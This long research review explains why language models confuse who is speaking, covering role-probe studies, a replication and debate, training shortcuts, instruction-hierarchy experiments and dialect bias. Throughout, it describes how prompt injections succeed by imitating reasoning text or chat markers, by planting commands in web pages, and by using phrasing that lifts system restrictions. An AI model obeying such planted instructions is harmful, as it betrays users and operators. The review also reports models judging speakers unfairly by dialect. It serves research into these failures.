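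Some of what the probe responds to is hardly style. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts immediately after a marker, so its first word has no space in front of it. The tokeniser treats that as a different token from the same word in the middle of a sentence. Ye and colleagues found that only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score by itself. The missing space comes from the structure of the format, but a model can pick it up from ordinary characters.

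An imitation's reasoning score also starts low and rises as the model reads more of the passage, which is what you would expect if the model were accumulating evidence about the speaker.

### Position and the system message

For system text, the deciding cue turned out to be position, not style or tags. A system message normally comes at the start of the stream, so a model could learn to recognise it by its place. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b. They stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the order of the turns, and inserted the model's usual system message, with its correct tags, 100 tokens in.

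The untagged text at the start of the stream, random bits of other people's chats, had a system score approaching 100%. The score then fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The real system message scored about 5%, much the same as the untagged text just before it, even though it had the right tags and wording. Even when the researchers put the system message in its normal place, the score dropped quickly over the course of the message.

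This might explain the older observation that system messages lose priority as they get longer. If the later part of a long system message no longer registers as system text, the model has no basis for ranking it above the user's wishes. To test this, the researchers used hidden states to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 prompts where the system message and the user conflicted. Given one prompt where the model followed the system message and one where it followed the user, the ratio of the system score to the user score correctly identified which was which 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the number of tokens and 50% for guessing. The scores therefore help predict behaviour here too, but leave much of it unexplained.

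gpt-oss-20b also had little reason to learn about system messages that appear 100 tokens into a conversation, since its format always opens with one. The experiment shows which cue the model follows when the two conflict. Other companies train their models on system messages differently, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to those models.

### Can the model tell a tag from a style?

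The paper's title and abstract make a claim about models, but the measurements come from a probe. The probe gives the same score to text that sounds like reasoning and text tagged as reasoning. The model may not distinguish the two, or it may distinguish them in a way this probe doesn't detect.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a hidden state consists of two numbers. A reasoning tag adds 1 to both, a user tag adds nothing, and a reasoning style adds 3 to the first number only. On neutral web text, both numbers are equally good evidence about the tag, so the probe adds them and predicts "reasoning" whenever the total is above 1. For reasoning-style text inside user tags, the numbers are 3 and 0, so the probe wrongly predicts "reasoning". It is even more confident than it would be about web text inside real reasoning tags, because the total is 3 rather than 2. A model that used only the second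 number would always identify the tag correctly, because that number is 1 under a reasoning tag and 0 under a user tag, whatever the style.

The probe in this example goes wrong because training on web text never penalized it for relying on the first number. Ye and colleagues held the content constant, which did keep their probe from learning to *use* style. But a probe trained without reasoning-style text does not learn to *ignore* that style either. A more direct test would train a probe on mismatched examples, such as reasoning-style passages inside user tags with "user" as the correct answer. If that probe classified new mismatches correctly, the hidden states would still contain the tag information for the model to use.

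In the notes to their write-up, Ye and colleagues say that tags and style "project to the same linear direction". This objection does not refute that claim, which is also true of the toy case. The paper's stronger claim, that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", goes too far. The probe learned to tell the tags apart on neutral text, which would have been impossible if the tags had left no trace there.

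There is also evidence that role tags can affect what models do when the wording gives no clue about the speaker. *The Self-Correction Illusion* describes experiments in which identical text containing a mistaken calculation, 5 × 16 = 96, appeared under different role tags. Across several model families, how readily models flagged the error depended on the tag.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a model's internal representation of a role into the hidden states of a user message. The model's claims about that message changed accordingly, even when the experimenters matched the positions of the messages. At least some models therefore use a representation of roles when they describe a message, but the experiment doesn't show whether they use the same representation when deciding whether to obey it.

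None of this shows that the models identify speakers reliably. If gpt-oss-20b reliably used something like the second number, passages that imitated its reasoning would have failed to sway it. The probe's critics and its authors can agree that style sways the model and that the tag often fails to correct this, but they still disagree about why. Edelman and colleagues call the original probe, which was trained on single messages, "an inconsistent interpretability tool". To use role probes as detectors, they retrained them on whole conversations made of random tokens.

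### A replication that could not settle the cause

Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, rebuilt the experiments on a single consumer graphics card and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The main results on gpt-oss-20b went in the same direction as the paper's, but the numbers differed. One of the main figures was about 87% at layer 8 but only about 67% at layer 12, the layer the paper used. Mogford accepts that the effect is real and that the probe measures something, but questions whether what it measures makes the model comply.

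Two explanations fit the finding that high reasoning scores go with high compliance. Imitation might raise the score, and the raised score might then make the model comply. Or imitation might raise the score and cause the compliance by some other route. Mogford compares the score to a lever in the first case and a thermometer in the second, since a thermometer can show who is ill but cooling it won't cure anyone.

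To find out, Mogford kept the text the same and steered the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its hidden states while it runs. The experiment used 16 harmful questions, each with an imitation of reasoning and a reworded version, and steered along the probe's reasoning direction. The reasoning score moved as intended, but the behaviour didn't. At the same score of about 93%, the reworded passages still succeeded 25% of the time and the imitations 75%. This seemed to be strong evidence that the probe's direction tracks the behaviour without causing it.

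But finding no effect is informative only if the method could have produced one. Mogford therefore built a direction designed to change compliance, from the difference between passages that had worked and passages that had failed, and steered along it. This also had little effect. Steering the reworded passages towards compliance lowered their compliance rate from 25% to 19%, a change of one question out of 16 in the wrong direction. Steering the imitations towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%, or two questions. Because the method barely changed the model's behaviour even with a direction built for that purpose, the lack of effect from the reasoning direction was not evidence of anything, and Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

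Steering had been too weak to change anything. Patching is a more forceful method that copies hidden states from one run into another. Mogford replaced the hidden states of the imitations with those of the reworded passages at three layers. Compliance fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. Swapping only the part that the role probe reads, amplified until it was large enough to have an effect, did no better than swapping an equally amplified random part. Patching therefore didn't show which part of the hidden state was responsible.

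Mogford leaned towards the thermometer explanation, without treating the matter as settled, because of two observations that do not depend on either method. One is that about 95% of the difference between the hidden states of the imitations and the reworded passages lies outside the directions that the probe reads. This is weak evidence, because we would expect it even if the lever explanation were true. Rewording changes much that has nothing to do with roles, and a small part of the difference can still be the part that matters.

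The other, more damaging observation is that the reasoning score did not predict which passages would work when Mogford looked only at passages in one style. Ye and colleagues had pooled all 626 passages, both imitations and reworded versions, and sorted them by score. Compliance rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability across a primary school, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but not within a single class. If the reasoning score only separates imitations from reworded passages, it adds little to the fact that imitations work better.

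The pooled result then depends on what the rewording changed, which was many things at once. The instruction was to alter syntax, repetition and terminology while keeping the content, but a passage can also lose emphasis, confidence or clarity. A researcher who commented on Mogford's post said that similar rewording had introduced "a bunch of confounds" in other work. The commenter also warned that steering can mislead when it is too weak or the examples are badly chosen.

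### The authors' reply

One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the directions the probes find are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and don't drive it. The team had also tried steering, but some good early results turned out not to be robust. The author said the paper's causal claim was instead that role confusion causes models to follow planted instructions. That claim can be true even if the probe's direction only measures role confusion.

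The defence relies on another experiment in the paper, which involved no rewording. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and varied only the surrounding text, which often stated or hinted who the command came from. They used 212 such framings in 1,000 trials and measured the user score on the command alone. The model carried out the command 2% of the time where the score was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

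The author argued that a correlation like this has three possible explanations: role confusion causes the compliance, the compliance causes the role confusion, or something else causes both. The second is impossible because the researchers measured role confusion before the model had produced a word. For the third to be true, the hidden factor would have to vary with the real role tags when the content is constant, since the probe learned from that variation. It would also have to respond to mere statements about who is speaking, and it would have to influence compliance. The author said that anything meeting all three conditions is either the role the model perceives or a component of it.

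The author defended the rewording experiment less firmly, granting in the reply that rewording changes many things at once, which makes a confound harder to rule out. The relationship between reasoning scores and compliance also shows up only when the scores vary widely, which the author believes is why the scores fail to predict compliance within one style.

The argument from the fixed command is the better of the two, but it has the same kind of gap as the toy case. The probe's score responds to both real tags and framings, but different components of the score may be responding to each. An employee who finds a note saying "the boss wants this paid today" may know that the boss did not write it and still pay because the claim seems credible. Similarly, a model could represent a command as part of a web page and still give weight to the statement that the user wants it. Its hidden states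 might then shift towards those for user text just because the passage is about the user.

Ye and colleagues partly answer this with a regression that controlled for the role each framing claimed. The user score still predicted compliance, and they estimate that a score ten percentage points higher multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.8. Explicit claims about the speaker therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because among framings that made the same claim, those with higher user scores tended to get more compliance. Role confusion is the most natural reading of this experiment, though not the only one.

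Both sides of the exchange studied gpt-oss-20b, and Mogford's interventions used only 16 questions. Even a firm answer for that model might not hold for others. When Edelman and colleagues asked a range of models directly whether a passage had come from a tool, some were more easily misled by wording and others by imitation formatting.

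## Why training leaves models leaning on style

A passage's true role is always given by the role name after the latest opening special token. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a two-layer network can read this name correctly throughout a conversation that contains false cues. False cues still misled the commercial models they tested, which are far larger, so the problem isn't a lack of capacity. The more likely cause is that training rewards other ways of telling roles apart just as much.

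### Cues that agree

Ye and colleagues note that tags and style are "perfectly correlated" in ordinary chat data. A model could learn to predict the replies well either by reading the tags or by recognising how users write. Training scores only the predictions, so both methods would get nearly the same score.

An invented example shows what can happen when the cues later disagree. Suppose a model has to decide whether a passage came from the user or from a tool, and starts out considering the two equally likely. The passage is a polite request, in a style 50 times as likely to come from a user as from a tool. It sits inside tool tags, but the model has learned to treat those as favouring "tool" by only 5 to 1. If style and tag are independent pieces of evidence, their log-odds add up:

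$$\log\frac{P(\text{user}\mid \text{style, tag})}{P(\text{tool}\mid \text{style, tag})} = \log\frac{P(\text{user})}{P(\text{tool})} + \log\frac{P(\text{style}\mid \text{user})}{P(\text{style}\mid \text{tool})} + \log\frac{P(\text{tag}\mid \text{user})}{P(\text{tag}\mid \text{tool})}$$

With these numbers, the sum is 0 + 3.9 − 1.6 = 2.3, or odds of 10 to 1 for "user", a probability of about 91%. The model gets the role wrong even though it has taken the tag into account. The software never puts tool tags around a user's message, so if the model treated the tag as decisive, the last term would be minus infinity and no amount of style could outweigh it.

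Ordinary training puts little pressure on the model to give the tag more weight. When the same request appears inside user tags, both cues favour "user" and the odds are 250 to 1, so the model already gives the right answer a probability of 99.6%. A tag a thousand times stronger could raise that by at most 0.4 percentage points. Tags help with messages whose style reveals nothing about the speaker, such as a bare "yes", so a model will probably learn to give them some weight.

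The role-probe scores for gpt-oss-20b happen to imply similar numbers. If user tags and tool tags are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the drop in the model's user score from user tags to tool tags implies ratios of about 48 to 1 for style and 7 to 1 for the tag. The same rough calculation for the other three models that Ye and colleagues probed gives between 4 to 1 and 7 to 1 for style, and less than 1.5 to 1 for the tag.

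### Asking models who said what

Edelman and colleagues make the cues conflict in a test they call "who said what". They give a model a finished conversation, pick a few words that occur in it exactly once, and ask the model whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No".

To make the content misleading, the researchers merged several consecutive messages from real conversations involving tools into one. The merged message had a single true role, but its middle passage came from a different speaker and still sounded like that speaker. To make the structure misleading, they filled the messages with random web text, so that the content gave no hint of the speaker, and added ordinary characters that imitated chat-format markers.

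Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than structure did. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer every time in both conditions. The claim that models identify speakers by style therefore fits some models much better than others.

The comparison between the two kinds of cue is rough. The researchers tried several imitation formats on each model and kept the most effective, so the structure results are a worst case. The results also depended on how they worded the question, and they warn that the trade-off between the two weaknesses is probably not as strong as it looks. The content condition is also ambiguous, because if a tool result contains a pasted request, a model that denies the request was a tool result may be describing who first wrote it.

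### A model small enough to inspect

To study how such habits form, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on an artificial language. Every message consists of random tokens, but user and tool messages have different token frequencies, which serve as their styles. The assistant's token frequencies depend on whether the previous message came from a user or a tool, so the model can predict the assistant's tokens well only if it identifies the source of that message.

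The training had three stages, like those of a real chat model. During pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers, and 10% had role names and markers made of ordinary tokens. During instruction tuning, special tokens marked every message, and style always matched role. During adversarial training, half of the conversations contained messages in the wrong role's style, but the assistant's reply still followed the true role.

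| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Nearly always correct | Correct |
| Another role's style | Fooled | Correct |
| Imitation markers, true role's style | Correct | Fooled |
| Imitation markers and another role's style | Fooled | Fooled, slightly less often |

The model was small enough for the researchers to see which tokens its prediction drew on. After instruction tuning, the model attended almost entirely to the content of nearby messages. After adversarial training, it attended to the latest role name that seemed to start a message, whether the marker before it was a real special token or an imitation. The model no longer relied on style, as the training intended, but it now relied on another unreliable cue.

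Their proof helps explain why adversarial training didn't lead the model to the correct rule. It describes a two-layer network that computes a score at each position $i$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\big[(1-w)\,C_j + w\,r_j\big]$$

A positive score means "user" and a negative one means "tool". $C_j$ measures content by averaging the log-odds that each token near position $j$ came from a user rather than a tool. $r_j$ is 1 if the token at position $j$ is the role name "user", −1 if it is "tool", and 0 otherwise. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine how much each position counts, and $w$ sets how much the network relies on role names rather than content. The parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly an imitation marker draws attention to the role name after it. At $\eta = 0$ the network can follow the correct rule, and at $\eta = 1$ an imitation marker works as well as a real one.

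Adversarial training on style pushes the network to rely more on role names, but not to lower $\eta$. If no conversation in the training data contains an imitation marker, changing $\eta$ doesn't change any hidden state or score. The correct rule and the gullible one therefore make identical predictions, so training can't favour either. Edelman and colleagues use this network to illustrate the problem and don't claim that training would produce these exact weights.

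The toy model learned about imitation markers only during pretraining, where markers made of ordinary tokens did show who was speaking. Something similar may happen to real models. The role-probe paper's first author, who posts on LessWrong as charlescye, presumes that pretraining data now contains many chat markers because AI conversations have spread across the web.

The toy model's early preference for style may partly reflect the mix of pretraining conversations the researchers chose. Content was the only available cue in nine out of ten of those conversations, and a different mix might have produced a different preference.

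### Training against one cue at a time

Edelman and colleagues then tested in a full-sized model whether robustness to one kind of cue carries over to the other. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B twice on the "who said what" task, once with misleading content and once with imitation markers. They evaluated both versions on false cues that appeared in neither version's training data.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
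|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The figures are the share of correct answers. Each version succeeded on new false cues of the kind it was trained against, so it did more than memorise its training examples. But training against imitation markers did not improve accuracy on misleading content, and training against misleading content only slightly improved accuracy on some imitation markers. This confirms the poor transfer seen in the toy model. It doesn't confirm that training against one cue makes the other more dangerous, because imitation markers already fooled the original Qwen every time.

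Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found a related problem in training meant to make models respect roles. They tested a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to rank system messages above user messages. They gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, then added a line telling it to ignore those restrictions. That line has authority in the system message, though not in a user message, because whoever writes the restrictions can also lift them.

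The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user message and 99.2% of the time when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so it was more sensitive to the role. The model had apparently learned to refuse when it saw a certain kind of sentence, regardless of which message the sentence was in. The fine-tuning would have looked successful in a test that placed such sentences only in user messages.

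To avoid rewarding that habit, Wang and colleagues trained another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message set a task and the user message was ambiguous. For example, "What if humans could live forever?" could be a question to answer or a sentence to classify as fact, opinion or hypothesis. The model had to treat the message as input for the system's task. After this training, it withstood 90% of attacks in one set, up from 10%, and 33% in two others, up from 4%.

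Wang and colleagues found in the remaining failures that the model had partly learned to carry out certain kinds of task, regardless of who set them. In one case, the system message told it to check for a password and the user asked for a grammar check. The model checked the grammar, a task similar to those in the system messages it was trained on. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the two scores from 33% each to 96% and 72%.

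The improved model used a different shortcut, treating the text nearest the start as the privileged instruction. Putting a few bland sentences about being an AI assistant before the real task in the system message cut its success on one test from 100% to below 50%. Blank filler had a similar effect, as did renumbering the token positions without adding any text. Ye and colleagues later found that gpt-oss-20b also uses position to identify system text, which suggests that the shortcut isn't limited to one small fine-tuning experiment.

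More varied training data reduced this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to appear in any training setup. This is plausible, because training data can rule out a cue only if it includes cases where that cue gives the wrong answer, and someone has to think of those cases first.

### When position, role and label come apart

Other experiments test which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. They measure obedience rather than speaker attribution, but they cover many more models and can separate the role from the cues that normally accompany it.

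In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied its position, the role it appeared under, and whether a plain-text label named its source. They tested 14 openly available models from three families, 12 of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 set-ups.

Position mattered a great deal, but its effect depended on whether the two conflicting lines were in the same message. When they were, models followed the first line between 72% and 95% of the time (not counting replies that followed neither). When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The boundaries between messages therefore affect what models do, which suggests that models don't ignore structure altogether.

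How much authority the role carried varied by model family. The researchers put an instruction from the operator, the company running the model, at the start of the system message, where it should outrank whatever follows. When later lines conflicted with it, the Qwen 3 models followed it 6% to 17% of the time, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which received it in the developer message, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank messages by role, so this may show that such training works, but the families also differ in chat format and other respects.

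Laddha and colleagues also compared the real role with a label that anyone could type. They sent the same operator policy either in the system message or as the first user message, with the same line of text naming its source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, in all 26 set-ups. Models may trust labels over roles, but the policy's position could also explain the drop. All three chat formats put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy also changed its position relative to them. The drop didn't appear in any set-up for formatting tasks, which involved no such tools.

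In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a different control to isolate the effect of the role. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as to answer in a data format and to answer in plain prose. They measured how often a model followed the system message when the user message contradicted it, and subtracted how often it preferred the same instruction when both were in the user message. A positive result means the system role adds authority.

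Three of the eight models tested were clearly more likely to follow an instruction because it came from the system: Gemma-4-31B by 45 percentage points, gpt-oss-20b by 20 and Gemma-4-E4B by 19. The effect was close to zero for two others, including Gemma-3-27B, whose format has no separate system role. It was negative for the remaining three, including Llama-3.1-8B, at 29 points. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them, so the instructions weren't too hard.

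The effect of wording also differed between models. When the user's message used phrasing typical of attempts to get around a model's rules, the two Llama models followed the system message 2% of the time or less, while the three models with positive results showed no comparable drop. A more authoritative system message raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

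Even the language of a message can help a model tell roles apart. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the conflicting instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 percentage points. Relative to the models' single-language performance, gains ranged from under 1% for GPT models to about 16% for Mistral models. Role tags are equally clear whether the languages match or differ, so a model that relied fully on the tags should gain nothing from the difference.

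### What pretraining may contribute

Most of these explanations concern the later stages of training, but the preference for style may begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of books, articles and forum threads. Few of these texts have role tags, so anything the model learns about who is speaking has to come mainly from the prose and any names and headings.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out a broader theory of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that predicting text well requires modeling the people in it. To continue a forum thread, for example, a language model has to simulate the participants, including their goals and writing styles. In one version of the theory, a pretrained model implicitly keeps a range of hypotheses about a text's context, such as "what sort of author wrote x". Post-training,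 meaning all training after pretraining, then mostly selects and refines one character, the assistant. Marks and colleagues think training tends to reuse abilities a model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes.

Their theory is about the character a model plays, not how it identifies who wrote its input. charlescye connected the two in a comment, suspecting that role behaviour is "inherited heavily from pretraining" and would be hard to override later. A commenter on *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection*, the LessWrong post about the role probes, suggested a possible mechanism in which style and tags compete to predict the role. Style has a head start because it was already useful in pretraining, when there were no tags.

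Wang and colleagues had made a similar guess about the models they trained. They suggested that pretrained models are very good at marking the first tokens of a text, but have weaker mechanisms for the markers between messages because pretraining data contains far less text in that format. This would explain why their model relied more on position than on markers.

There is good evidence that a model can learn an author's style just by learning to predict words. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports training a separate model on each author's works and attributing new texts to the author whose model predicted them best. Every attribution was correct. Models trained only on function words such as "the" and "of" still learned patterns specific to each author, while models trained only on sequences of parts of speech mostly struggled to. But the experimenters attributed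 the texts by comparing models, so the result doesn't show that a single model identifies the author of each passage as it processes the text.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined six pretrained models and their post-trained versions, using German texts written by people or AI systems. Probes of the pretrained models' hidden states could distinguish the two kinds of text, so pretraining does leave a model with information about authorship. However, simple classifiers based on short sequences of words could do the same, and the models made little use of this information in their answers. They often rated human writing as more likely than AI writing to be AI-generated. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

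Laubrock also found that a small amount of later training can change how a model uses what it has learned. When he added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to the fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were the wrong way round on chat messages. This is some evidence against the idea that habits from pretraining are hard to override, though answering a question about authorship is different from deciding whose instructions to follow.

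*Who is In Charge?* builds on an earlier finding that models often ignored the priority of system messages over user messages, yet deferred to social cues such as authority, expertise or consensus. This also fits the pretraining account, because ordinary writing is full of people deferring to experts and bosses, whereas the ranking of system over user exists only in chat formats. However, post-training could have produced the same pattern if its examples also rewarded deference to such cues.

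Some results from Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training can blur roles too. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a human was flipping a coin to decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model was continuing the human's words, so the assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant. It still gave the outcome leading to the harmless task a probability of 88%, and the other outcome 1%. Across 50 variants of the experiment, the pretrained version typically put the chances at around 50%. In this case, post-training carried the assistant's preferences into the human's turn.

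Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains, and they expect post-training to matter more as companies do more of it. The differences between models also limit what pretraining can explain. Every model in these experiments was pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, yet misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, while it always fooled Qwen3.5-27B until a modest amount of fine-tuning corrected Qwen's behaviour. Pretraining may well predispose models to rely on style, but testing that would require models with different pretraining data but the same post-training.

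## Judging people and answers by how they write

If models learn to rely on style before they see a role tag, style should also affect their judgements on matters unrelated to roles. People already use models to mark essays, screen job applications and help review scientific papers, and in each case the wording might influence a decision that ought to depend on something else.

Researchers usually test for this by writing the same message in two styles, asking a model the same question about each version, and comparing the answers. If the two texts mean the same thing, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the style. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners in a "matched guise" experiment hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

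### When style is fair evidence

A model can be right to respond differently to the two versions. If someone asks why the sky is blue in the words of a seven-year-old, a good answer is simpler than one written for a physicist, because the wording is a reasonable clue to who is asking when the model isn't told. But a model is wrong to mark down a correct sum because the student used slang, since the working is on the page and the slang adds no information about whether it is right.

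A fair judge should sometimes ignore style even when it carries statistical information. Suppose speakers of some dialect were convicted more often than other people. A defendant's dialect would then help predict the verdict, but a court should base its verdict on what the defendant did.

It is hard to change only the style of a text. "The drug works" and "The drug may work" differ in tone, but also in what they claim. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to change their prompts as little as possible when rewriting them in other varieties of English. Their standard prompt asks for a short one-sentence response. The African American version opens with "Yo" and adds that the writer needs some help, which the standard prompt doesn't mention. If a model responds differently to the two, the appeal for help could be the reason.

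Human checks catch some of these problems. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), annotators read 360 prompts reworded to resemble non-native speakers' English, and a prompt passed only if it kept its meaning and key information. An edit can also make a text worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that both methods of making a model's stories less predictable also produced many broken stories, which a judge would have been right to mark down.

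### Familiar sentence patterns

The simplest kind of style is the grammatical pattern of a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern, and Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that a model still answered "France". This example proves little by itself, because a model might answer "France" to almost anything that mentions Paris.

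For a better test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, on 21,606 statements. Each statement linked two names, such as a place and its country, or a work and its genre. Each type of fact always appeared in its own grammatical pattern. They then changed the wording, the pattern or both, and measured how often the model still completed the statement with the right name. These are the results for the largest version, which has 13 billion parameters:

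| Wording | Pattern the model had learned for this type of fact | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words that fit the pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Borrowing a pattern from another type of fact cut accuracy from 94% to 40%, although the fact was the same. The antonyms reversed the sentence's meaning but barely changed accuracy. The model had clearly learned to use the pattern as a cue. However, random words reduced accuracy to 13%, so the words still had to make some kind of sense, and the nonsense question about Paris isn't typical of what these models did. The pattern also perfectly predicted the type of fact in the training data, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut, but not how often they learn it from ordinary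 text.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in existing models. GPT-4o labeled the sentiment of tweets with 69% accuracy when the reworded instructions used a pattern that counted as familiar, and 36% when they didn't. The researchers didn't know what GPT-4o had been trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. A model that fails on one version of a question will probably fail on a close rewording too, so this method guarantees some of the drop. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both conditions. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, and they didn't test any reasoning models.

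Newer models are still sensitive to how a question is phrased. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on the same logical problems, worded in several forms. Average accuracy ranged from about 68% to 71% across the five positive forms and from 29% to 58% across the negated forms. The worst form was "does it not follow that", on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each lost 60 points or more.

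These errors may come partly from a mismatch between how the models and the scoring interpret the question, not only from faulty logic. In ordinary English, someone who answers "yes" to "Does it not follow that she is late?" usually means that it does follow, although read literally the answer means that it doesn't. A model that had picked up the ordinary usage would answer as most people do and be marked wrong under literal scoring. This would also explain why some of the strongest models had the largest drops.

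Some evidence suggests that models rely less on grammar as they get larger. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) studied how models learn artificial languages that break the rules of human ones. Small models such as GPT-2 depended heavily on grammatical structure, while models with billions of parameters coped with the strange grammar as long as the meaning stayed coherent. But all the OLMo-2 models have at least a billion parameters, and the largest resisted the shortcut no better than the smallest. Models may not be able to separate grammar from meaning completely. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that hidden states encode the two partly separately, but that removing the grammatical part also disturbed the information about meaning.

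### Dialect and the person behind it

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched-guise experiment to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and their translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

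The researchers put each tweet $t$ into a prompt $v(t)$, such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", and measured how probable the model considered an adjective $x$ as the next word. For $n$ pairs of tweets, the association between the adjective and the dialect is the average log ratio

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid v(t_i^{\text{African American}}))}{P(x\mid v(t_i^{\text{Standard}}))}$$

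A positive value means the model associates the adjective more with the African American version. At 0.7, the adjective would typically be about twice as probable after that version.

Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951: "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, but only negative ones when the dialect was the only clue to the speaker's race. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said about race but had no clear effect on how they responded to the dialect.

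The same bias affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. A tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of guilt, so any gap between matched texts here is an error.

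Those percentages combine the matched pairs with a second set of tweets that weren't translations of each other, so some of the gap may come from what people wrote about. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave broadly consistent results. They also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general dislike of non-standard writing couldn't explain the stereotypes. Translation can also change the meaning. In African American English, an unchanging "be" describes something habitual, so "he be late" means that he is usually late, and "he is late" would be a poor translation.

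All of those models are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tweets to DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and a small GPT-4 model, which rated them from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally rated the Standard American version better, though most of the gaps were small or moderate. The bias was worse when they saw both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's gaps, measured relative to how much they varied between pairs, grew by 52% on average. Some other Llama models didn't show a consistent increase. This matters for hiring, where a model may well be comparing candidates with each other.

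The largest gaps in the one-at-a-time test were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, ratings that could be defended as judgements about how formal the writing was. But the models also rated the African American versions lower on intelligence, which isn't a matter of style.

The effect also appears with German dialects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired 350 texts from Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects with standard German translations. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. In one task, a model read texts by two writers and chose which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. All ten models showed bias against the dialect writers. People in Germany tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but in a word-association task the models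 linked them with unfriendliness.

Bui and colleagues found that the bias was even stronger when the prompt simply stated that someone wrote in a dialect. Kondapally and colleagues saw a similar effect in two of their models when they compared tweets side by side. Hofmann and colleagues' models, by contrast, judged people more favorably when race was explicit. The results may differ because companies trained their models to avoid insulting racial groups but did not consider speakers of dialects such as Bavarian.

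Haq and Saldías summarise research on possible sources of the bias. African American Language makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic quality filters remove it. Reward models, which score replies during later training, also tend to give higher scores to more standard English.

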